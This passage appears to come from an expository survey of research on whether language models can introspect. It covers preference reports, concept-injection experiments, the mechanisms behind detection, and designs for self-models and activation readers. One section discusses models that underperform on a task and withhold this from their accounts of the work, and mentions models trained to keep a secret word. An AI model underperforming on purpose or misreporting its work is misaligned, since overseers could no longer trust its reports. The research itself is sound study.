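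Choosing a fair observer is also harder for language models than for people. An exact copy of a model that receives the same text will compute the same activations, so it is hardly an outsider. A very different model may do badly because it is less capable, while a similar one may do well because it tends to behave the same way. Binder's approach deals with one of these problems by training the observer on the subject's behaviour, which makes up for a lack of familiarity. In another approach, suggested alongside the complaint, a model with lasting memory predicts its own choices in later conversations. Observers would predict the same choices after seeing more of the model's history than it retains.

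### Reporting learned preferences

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report how much different considerations influenced their choices, a test researchers have also run on people choosing homes. They trained a model to choose on behalf of invented characters with random preferences, using examples of choices but never describing the preferences. When asked how heavily it had weighted each consideration, the model could report accurately, and training made its reports more accurate.

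Atkinson and colleagues used the same task to look for differences inside the network between models that report accurately and models that don't. Each character in their experiment gives every option a value:

value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Here *x* is an attribute's position in its possible range, from 0 to 1, and *p* is a random weight between −100 and 100. Suppose a character gives a washing machine's noise a weight of 100 and its price a weight of −40, and is choosing between two machines that differ only in these attributes. Machine A scores 0.2 for noise and 0.1 for price, so these attributes contribute 16 to its value. Machine B scores 0.6 and 0.9, so they contribute 24. The character chooses B, although it is louder and more expensive, so an observer who relied on common sense would get the character's preferences wrong.

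The researchers saved versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, at different points in its training. They used the model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each factor, then compared these estimates with the weights it reported in separate conversations, where it could not see those choices.

| Correlation | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
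| Between intended weights and the model's choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between the model's choices and its reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The early version could choose well but could not accurately report the weights behind its choices. That ability appeared later, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. Smaller models from the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate.

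To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training from one set of layers at a time. The later version depended on changes five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues think a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that put information into words to use it. They tested this on a 40-layer model, and its reports were markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40. Global workspace theory implies something similar for people.

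The researchers then created 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate reporter trained on the same character. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and calculated how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 would mean the model used the same components in the same proportions for both tasks, while a score near 0 would mean the patterns had almost nothing in common. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

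These scores only estimate what the components do, so the researchers also switched components on and off. They switched on the ones that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's performance returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of performance. This supports the idea that their choices and reports have a common cause, which a grounded report requires.

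The method can distinguish the two groups on average, but their scores overlap too much for it to identify every accurate model. Some accurate models had low scores, and may have arrived at the right weights in a way that had little to do with their choices.

A model might report the right cause without having observed its own decision. It could have learned that a character likes noisy washing machines and used this knowledge both to choose and to report. Likewise, the people choosing homes may have reported long-standing preferences. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have accurate, grounded knowledge of an influence on its choices, but it doesn't show that the model can describe how one forward pass turned five weights into an answer.

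### Questions that disturb the state

A model's report about its state can also go wrong because asking the question changes that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They tested whether the models' ratings of their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity matched their activations. For each quality, they built a probe, a formula that estimates from the activations how strongly the quality is present. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in a separate branch, so that the question would not affect the rest of the conversation.

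The ratings were only weakly related to the activations before the question. Where a rating and its probe were positively related, the probe explained on average only 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The probe explained 13.6 per cent when the researchers measured the activations at the start of the reply instead. As the conversations went on, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

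Martorell and Bianchi also read the probes at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, to separate the question's effect from ordinary changes between turns. Relative to this baseline, the question shifted the probe scores by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted them just as much, so the disturbance did not depend on asking about feelings. Asking in a separate branch keeps the question from affecting the conversation, but the model still bases its rating on activations the question has altered.

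When Martorell and Bianchi changed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and quality, so the ratings weren't simply invented. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. A model's rating of happiness may therefore depend on its activations without measuring happiness in particular.

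Mill answered Comte that people can remember a thought a moment later. The same could apply to a language model, because later passes can use results stored before the question. But the ratings were only weakly related to the earlier activations, which suggests that these models made little use of those results. Much larger models might do better, although size made no clear difference within the range Martorell and Bianchi tested.

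### Trained denial and withheld information

Training can change what a model says about its inner states without changing the states. If developers reward a model for saying that it has feelings, or for saying that it has none, it will learn to say so whatever is happening in its activations, so neither answer is evidence of whether it has feelings.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. Each model chose a creative-writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and answered a survey about what the activity had been like. Across 4,595 conversations, models denied having preferences 11.4 per cent of the time at the start and denied having experiences 18 per cent of the time in the survey. Some models changed markedly within a conversation, with GPT-5.1's rate of denial rising from 5 to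 85 per cent.

Models that denied having preferences at the start were also much more likely to deny having experiences later. DeTure attributes the denials to training and calls them misrepresentation. Training is a plausible cause, but the benchmark only counts denials. To test the cause, researchers would have to compare versions of a model that differ only in the relevant training. It is also unclear which denials are false. A model that chooses a writing prompt on request shows a preference only in the weak sense of selecting one option over another, and the choice doesn't show that the model has experiences.

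A model may give a false report about itself, or none, because it lacks access to the relevant information or because it tends to withhold information that it can use elsewhere. For example, it might do worse on one kind of task than it could and leave this out of its account of the work. A model can withhold information without consciously intending to, as long as the information about its state is available for a report and something else prevents the model from reporting it.

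Researchers can look for withheld information by changing the consequences of a report, or what it would reveal, without changing the process being reported. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons at a higher rate, which suggests that it was often capable of reporting inserted text. If a model fails to report something whatever the instructions and rewards, that is stronger evidence of inability, though the failure might still reflect deeply trained habits.

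A model's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 could be a test case. Researchers could train the model on correct descriptions of its traced calculations, then ask how it solves unfamiliar tasks that require other methods. To rule out general knowledge as the source of its answers, they would train a second model on the same descriptions and ask it to explain the first model's calculations. If the first model described its new methods more accurately than the second did, and its descriptions changed when researchers altered the calculations, it would have shown some access to a procedure inside a forward pass.

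## Experiments that alter a language model's internal state and ask it to report

Researchers who study human introspection need an independent measure of the state a person describes, but with a language model they can create the state themselves. They add the activation pattern for a known concept, such as bread, while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and ask the model what it notices. The prompt doesn't show whether they added anything, so a model that detects the addition must be using information that isn't in the prompt.

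Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests Claude models. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models with publicly available weights, and they disagree about what it measures.

### Adding a concept to the activations

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply began. The next step was to subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". Whatever the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, cancels out. The remainder is the concept vector:

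v = a(bread) − a(average)

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations are (3, 1, 4) for bread and (1, 1, 2) on average, the concept vector is (2, 0, 2). To inject it, researchers multiply it by a strength, α, and add the result to the activations, h, that the layer has computed for some other text:

h′ = h + αv

If those activations are (5, 2, 1) and the strength is 2, they become (9, 2, 5), and the later layers work with the altered numbers. Some researchers rescale the vector first. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), for example, give every vector a length of 1 in *Detecting the Disturbance*. A strength of 2 therefore isn't comparable across papers.

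Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on only some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued throughout the reply. The injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, at a strength of 2 or 4.

Another language model scored the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because a strong injection can make a model write "bread" in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The model can then read the word and infer that something is wrong, as any reader could. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, one reply first denied any injected thought, then described the model's state as "my typical amphitheaters"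 before reporting an injection, so it failed under the scoring rules.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state and would change if the state changed. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, because training taught it to say so, is accurate but not grounded.
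- **Internality.** The state affects the description by a route inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers something about its state before putting it into words.

Concept injection tests accuracy and grounding directly, because the researchers know what they added and can run the same prompt without it. The rule about the order of the reply addresses internality. Metacognitive representation is harder to test. If researchers inject the pattern for love and a model completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the injection may only have made that word more likely, without any representation of the model's own state. Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less likely, since the pattern for love doesn't directly favor the word "yes". Lindsey regards success on this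 question as only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

### How often Claude succeeded

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength found in a search over many settings. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any other standard Claude model reported one. That is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still far below 20. Claude Opus 4 did about as well. The other models did worse, and the more capable ones among them were not reliably better.

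With weak injections, the model usually reported detecting nothing, though the injection sometimes clearly affected its wording. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". With strong injections, it lost track of the question, claimed to see specks of dust, or produced garbled text.

Even successful replies contained details that nobody could check. After Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, the model called the thought "overly intense". Lindsey could verify the injection and its link to capitals or shouting, but the rest may be confabulation. At a suitable strength, reversed concept vectors led the model to report a thought roughly as often as ordinary ones did, but the words it named showed no pattern. The model can therefore correctly report an injected thought and still make up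 its content.

The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

### Words that the model did not choose

Users can write part of a Claude model's reply, which developers call prefilling. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the internal pattern for bread while the model was processing the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

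The injection had this effect only if it came before the prefilled word. So the model appears to rely partly on activations stored before the word appeared to judge whether it meant to say it, much as a person might remember what she had intended to say. The reasons it invented resemble those people gave in the choice-blindness experiments.

The injection changed how the model represented the sentence, so the model may instead have judged that "bread" suited the sentence, not that it had planned to say it. In a related test, Claude models could often name an injected word and still copy the sentence exactly, so an injection need not overwrite the text. But a model could reproduce every word of a sentence and still represent its topic wrongly.

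Injections in this test worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injections at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts had little effect, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations. The model had to write out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. Lindsey measured how closely the activations matched the concept vector for that word.

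All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it to some extent when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the representation faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text, whereas in older models it was still present in that layer.

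Being able to change an internal state is different from being able to observe it. A person can picture an aquarium on request without knowing how her brain produces the picture. Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

### A signal that fades before the answer

In Lindsey's main test, the injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters during a scripted opening exchange. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The model could answer correctly only by using results stored from the opening exchange. This resembles Mill's method of studying a thought from memory.

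The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes".

| Prompt | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" after an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question with a document on how such introspection could work | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how later passes can use stored results and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Anyone who tested the model with only the question would have concluded that it couldn't detect injections.

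Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent a few layers from the end, then dropped sharply in the final two or three. The network therefore contained information about the injection that mostly didn't reach its answer.

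Other prompts also brought this information out, besides those that correctly explained the mechanism. The most effective one asked vaguely whether a concept seemed especially salient and included meaningless filler text. With that prompt, the model averaged 84 per cent correct across trials with and without an injection, where guessing would give 50. The model performed about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights as when the description was true, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention had occurred. Although the explanatory document helped this model, it reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

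### How a model comes to answer "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection affects the model's answer, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found two kinds of features. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, are each sensitive to a particular direction of change and become more active as the injection gets stronger. "Gates", in later layers, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and make "yes" more likely.

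To test this account, the researchers reset the leading gates to their normal values during injected trials, and the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials with no injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The gates therefore help cause the model's reports of injection, but do not fully account for them.

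This mechanism develops mainly in post-training, which turns a network that predicts text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3 per cent) as in trials with one. In another model, with published versions from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and training to imitate good replies was not enough to produce it.

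Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the activations that makes models refuse requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the network on every trial, which improved detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Many of the failures in the standard test may therefore come from a learned tendency to deny inner states rather than from missing information.

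### Detecting without identifying

Naming the injected concept is in one way less impressive than detecting it. If researchers add the pattern for bread near the end of a network, it is no surprise that the model writes "bread". Macar and colleagues measured naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and letting it name the concept. Resetting the gates, which had cut detection by about three-quarters, reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so the two abilities rely on largely different parts of the network.

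In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen and Llama models, in more than 87,000 trials across their first two experiments. The models could detect an injection but often named the wrong concept. The detection rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies, so they overstate how often an injection led to a correct report.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that success also depends on which concept is injected. They gave their Qwen model a list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice near the end of the network. With the most favourable prompt, the model correctly picked "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but it never correctly picked "cats" or "bread".

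Training can improve a model's ability to detect and name injected concepts. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and to name 71.2 per cent of new concepts. But a model may learn a method that works only for this task, so its success is weak evidence of what untrained models can do.

### A general bias towards "yes"

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. It might also make the model less certain in general, spreading probability more evenly over the possible answers (higher entropy). Since the model usually answers "no", either effect would produce more "yes" answers, which would look like detection.

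To check whether injecting concepts makes a model more likely to say "yes" in general, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This control could miss a general bias if the model was almost certain to answer "no". Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 for every question. A question about injected thoughts might start with odds of 1 to 20, which would become even, so the model would say "yes" half the time. A question about whether people can breathe under water might start at 1 to 20,000, which would become 1 to 1,000, and the researchers would probably see no change.

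Victor Godet found evidence of such a bias in a Mistral model, where injections favoured "yes" by a similar amount for the introspection question and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' controls also suggest a bias. Injections barely changed the probability of "yes" for questions with obvious answers, but changed it by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several of the prompts, the probability shifted more for these questions than for the introspection question.

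But a constant bias cannot explain all their results. With the explanatory document, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80, but with the question alone it multiplied them by only 1.5. If the larger factor had applied in both cases, the model would have said "yes" to the question alone about 14 per cent of the time, not 0.3 per cent. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the document may have changed how strongly the bias acted.

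Macar and colleagues argue that detection is not just a simple bias toward answering "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model could detect and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions led the model to report a thought. That should never happen if detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the model in a single "yes" direction. Greater uncertainty could still explain the result, since a push in either direction could make the model less certain. Random vectors are better evidence against that explanation. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors hardly changed the answers, so a disturbance has to be more than noise to have much effect.

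After a concept such as bread is injected, a model might also claim to detect a thought because it is inclined to talk about bread and answering "yes" lets it do so. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model, if it detected nothing, to talk about any concept it liked. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

### Asking where the injection was

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with a question that a bias towards "yes" would not help them answer. The prompt contained ten labelled words or word fragments. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier words of its own to draw on.

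| Model | Named the right position (10% by chance) | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages cover six ways of labelling the positions, and results varied widely among them. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues also used the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the success rates would probably be lower for typical concepts. Even so, a general bias or greater uncertainty could not have helped the models name the correct position. Both Godet and Hahami and colleagues also found that models scored above chance on location tests even though a bias explained at least part of their "yes" answers.

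Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model named any position. One or two heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, largely determined which position it named. The researchers took the outputs of the 32 heads from a trial with an injection at one position and combined them with the outputs of the router heads from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' trial in about 38 to 40 per cent of trials, and the other position in only 3 to 5 per cent.

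When the researchers reset the 32 heads to their normal values, the models answered "none" more often, even when the router heads carried information about the location. So a model can have information about a change and fail to report it, as the Qwen model did with the question alone.

Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head was critical in Gemma. The difference may be due to the task. To report where an injection was, a model has to carry information from that position to the answer, and attention heads move information between positions.

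### Altered activations and odd prompts

A model could pass many of these tests by detecting anything unusual in its state, without detecting tampering specifically. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials in which someone had altered it, so success doesn't show which of the two the model was reporting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its activations.

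When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing unusual", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. But they also classed gaslight trials, which manipulate the model through the text, as injections. This could be a reasonable choice when neither answer fits, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer for text manipulation. Llama then performed near chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen tended to answer "nothing unusual". Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

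Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. The models' mistakes are striking because anyone reading the prompt could have identified the trials that included the instruction to be obsessed. Some of the errors may therefore come from difficulty with the task itself, but if a model confuses a visible instruction with a change to its activations, its reports about either are unreliable.

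Lederman and Mahowald tested one way such an alarm might work. Injecting "bread" makes the model predict text about bread, so the actual prompt becomes improbable under its predictions, and the model may infer that something is wrong. They found that this could explain some of the detections but not all.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. They trained simple classifiers that, like an outside observer, had only the words of the input and none of the network's processing of them. These classifiers did at least as well as the models. In one test about conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt says (that the capital of France is Rome, for example), a classifier given only two names was right 57 per cent of the time on one measure, compared with 48 per cent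 for Gemma. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

Their more basic objection is that a model could detect an alteration without representing its own states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would depend on the state and would often be right, but the rule would have no concept of an activation. Singh and colleagues compare a model that introspects in the strong sense to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them.

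Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, provided the report depends on an internal change and does not simply translate that change into words. They also found that their models did not reliably name the concept's position when the prompt contained the concept's name but nothing was injected, so in that task, at least, the models were not just detecting an odd word.

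Much of this disagreement is about the definition of introspection. If it means learning about one's own state by a route that others lack, a sensitive anomaly detector is enough, because nobody can tell from the prompt that an injection took place. None of these experiments has demonstrated introspection in the sense of representing a state as one's own. On either definition, the report "someone injected a thought" overstates what the model detected if it detected only that something was unusual.

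### What an injection tells a model about itself

Of the four grades of access, the evidence is strongest for occurrence. Some models can sometimes detect that something has happened in their activations. The location tests add evidence for something like timing, but a position in a prompt differs from a moment in the computation, and nobody asked the models which layer had been changed.

When a model reports a thought about bread, it identifies a concept in its activations but does not show that it knows which of its answers the concept affected. When Opus 4.1 denied having any injected thought while writing about the calm ocean, the concept influenced its reply without the model reporting it. In the prefilling test, an injection led the model to claim as its own a word that the experimenter had chosen.

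The tests did not examine whether models can report the procedures they use, and an ordinary computation may be much harder to report than an injected concept. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit the prompt. The features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 fitted the prompt, so a mechanism that detects out-of-place patterns would not be expected to respond to them.

Researchers could narrow this gap by altering a step in a calculation instead of adding an unrelated topic. For a sum, they might change either the model's estimate of its size or its last digit, then ask the model which one they had changed. They would have to choose changes that left the final answer the same, or fix the answer themselves, so that the model couldn't infer the change from a wrong total.

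### Where the dispute stands

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing tests on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. That judgement rests partly on the assumption that current training methods are unlikely to produce introspection. Someone who expected training to produce it would need less evidence to accept the positive results, but would still have to explain why Singh and colleagues' models confused prompts with injections.

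Shiller doesn't regard the question as settled, because the most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, and outside researchers cannot alter the activations of these models. Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude for the same reason. Lindsey tested only models released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20 per cent figure may not apply to newer ones. Shiller argues that researchers with access to the companies' models now have to show that these models differ from the open ones. Anthropic could begin by giving its models the gaslight and location tests.

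## Designing an AI system's model of itself

The experiments on language models mostly test whatever introspective access a model happens to have. Engineers can also build in such access by choosing which internal states a system keeps, which of its parts can read them, and how it learns to describe them. Evidence about people can only partly guide these choices, because fast processing limits self-observation in a brain but not in a computer.

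### The same speed with different limits

A model that generates 50 tokens a second, with one forward pass per token, spends about 20 milliseconds on each pass. That is roughly the interval between the signals for gender and identity in the face recordings. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by the roboticist Eric Jang, estimates that people decide where to look and how to move about ten times a second. At that rate, the model completes about five passes in the time a person takes to make one such decision.

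Models resemble people in two other ways. A model's report takes much longer than the process it describes. An explanation of 100 tokens takes 100 passes, or two seconds, while the decision it explains may have taken one pass. A model's procedures are also stored in its weights, which later passes use but cannot inspect, just as one rule in Soar cannot inspect another.

A person's mental traces fade, often within a few hundred milliseconds, while software can store a model's activations for years. Researchers can also recreate the activations by running the model on the same text again, or change one and observe the effect. Slowing face recognition tenfold is only a thought experiment for people, but anyone can run a model on hardware that is ten times slower, and it will compute the same activations and give the same report.

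An exact replay requires the same software and settings. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 chose between an odd and an even number. Its choice could depend on small numerical differences in how the computer ran the model.

A model's ability to report something depends on what its later computation can read. Each layer can read what earlier passes had computed by the time they reached the same depth. If an 80-layer model has identified a borrower as risky by the end of layer 30, later passes can read this at layer 31 and have 50 layers to put it into words. They have only two if the model identifies the risk at layer 78. The final layer's result reaches later passes only through the token that the software selects. This fits Atkinson and colleagues'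 finding that models reported their preferences more accurately when training changed only the earlier layers.

A report also depends on what training has taught the model to say, so information within reach may still not appear in it.

### Why a report has to leave things out

Suppose each of the model's 80 layers produces 8,192 values at every token position, and each value takes up 16 bits. For each position, the model computes:

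80 × 8,192 × 16 = 10,485,760 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). The model therefore computes over 600,000 times as many bits at each position as it can express in one token. An explanation of 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,500 bits, less than a thousandth of what the model computes at a single position.

However, 10.5 million bits is the storage size of the values, which contain far less information. Each layer mostly passes on what it received and adds something to it, so much of the information is repeated across layers. Once the weights are fixed, the text also determines all the activations. A 1,000-token prompt contains at most 17,000 bits, but anyone with the model can use it to recreate all 10.5 billion bits of its activations.

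People can't tell from the text what the network will do with it, so a report is useful. But the report has to select the few facts that answer the question, and it can mislead by leaving out the fact that decided the matter, even if every statement in it is true.

Engineers have several ways to obtain such a summary, and can combine them.

| Design | How it works | Accuracy | Cost | Typical failure |
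|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored logs | Software records inputs, results and settings, and sometimes activations | Exact for whatever it records | Low for text, very high for activations | Shows what happened but not why |
| Chain of thought | The model writes down intermediate results, which later passes read | Good when the task requires the written steps | Time to generate more text | Omits influences on the answer |
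| Self-model for control | A simple internal model tracks the system's state and helps to steer it | Deliberately coarse | Probably low, but largely untested in language models | Leaves out how the system works |
| Activation reader | A separate model describes activations in words | Better on general themes than on details | Training, and sometimes hundreds of tokens per reading | Invents details and rarely identifies causes |
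| Trained self-report | The model learns from questions about itself with known answers | Good on questions like those in training | Many checked answers | Gives convincing but false answers to other questions |

### Logs and working notes

Programs could explain some of their decisions long before language models existed. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had an explanation system that could cite the rules behind its advice, because people had written those rules one by one in a readable form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats MYCIN as a forerunner of models that explain themselves.

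In *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that a robot should store its beliefs and goals as sentences in formal logic, and be able to observe these sentences and form new ones about them. Such a robot might record that it believes a door is locked, that it inferred this from something it heard an hour ago, and that it doesn't know who has the key. McCarthy also wanted the robot to keep a journal of its past beliefs and actions, and to record how it reached its beliefs so that it could revise them if a reason for them turned out to be wrong.

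This proposal depends on each belief being a separate, readable sentence. In a language model, a belief is a pattern spread over many numerical values that are also part of other patterns. Engineers can log these values, but they still need a way to interpret them.

Logging the activations also takes a lot of storage. At 10.5 million bits per position, a 1,000-token loan application would produce about 1.3 gigabytes, and a million applications would produce 1.3 petabytes. The lender can instead store the text, the model version and its settings, which take a few kilobytes per application, and engineers can recompute the activations whenever someone asks about a decision. This works only as long as the lender keeps the old model and the software that ran it.

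Like McCarthy's journal, a chain of thought is a kind of log in readable sentences, and the model itself uses it. At 50 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 20 seconds to an answer. The planted-hint tests showed that a chain of thought is not a complete record of what influenced the answer, but it is often the best place to start. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) is about models that read activations, yet it concludes that in many settings people could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

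### A self-model for control

A system may need a model of itself for reasons other than explaining itself to people. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to help control it, much as a model of the arm helps to guide a reach. The model represents what attention is on and what is likely to happen next, but not the neurons that produce it, so people who rely on the model to describe their awareness will sincerely describe something that seems to have no mechanism.

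An engineer could give a language model a simplified model of its own processing, such as a small component that predicts which parts of a document the network will rely on, or how likely it is to make a mistake. A lender could use the second prediction to send doubtful cases to a person. Engineers can test whether the component is useful by removing it and checking whether the system makes more mistakes or passes on the wrong cases. But the component's reports would be as simplified as the model behind them, so it might correctly flag a case as doubtful without containing any information about why.

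*LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, by Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, tests whether teaching a model to detect its own states gives it more control over them. They used concept injection to train two versions of Gemma 3 27B, one only to detect an injection and the other also to name the concept. On 50 concepts not used in training, both versions detected every injection without a false alarm, and the second named the concept correctly 84.6 per cent of the time.

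These skills transferred little to related tasks. The version trained only to detect injections named 2.6 per cent of the injected concepts. Neither kind of training significantly changed how well the model could strengthen a concept in its activations when told to think about it. When asked whether six injected concepts were living or nonliving, the untrained model and both trained versions called concrete, symbols and spears "living".

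The last test was very small, and the other results come from one model. Still, the results suggest that a network can learn to detect and name changes to its state without acquiring a self-model it can use for other purposes. Thompson and colleagues think that in people the need to control attention probably came first and led to introspection. They suggest training a model to control its concepts and then testing whether it detects them better.

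### Models that read activations

Another approach leaves the original model as it is and trains a second one to interpret its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. The researchers put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and add the recorded activations, v, to the oracle's own activations at that position, h. They first rescale v so that it is as long as h:

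h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), rescaling it to that length gives (0, 5), and adding this to h gives (3, 9). The prompt then continues with a question, such as whether the original text was positive.

The oracles learned from about a million example questions with known answers. The questions covered instructions the original model had received, the text it was reading, and the words just before or after a passage. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters and the equivalent of 90 for one with 70 billion.

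One test used models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. The oracle's training data included no activations from models with secrets.

An oracle can also succeed without finding anything beyond the text, by reconstructing the surrounding words from the activations and reasoning from those words. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had another model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received only the activations from the first part. Training on such questions made the oracle's answers more specific, which gave it more chances to be wrong. But its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent as the researchers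 made further changes.

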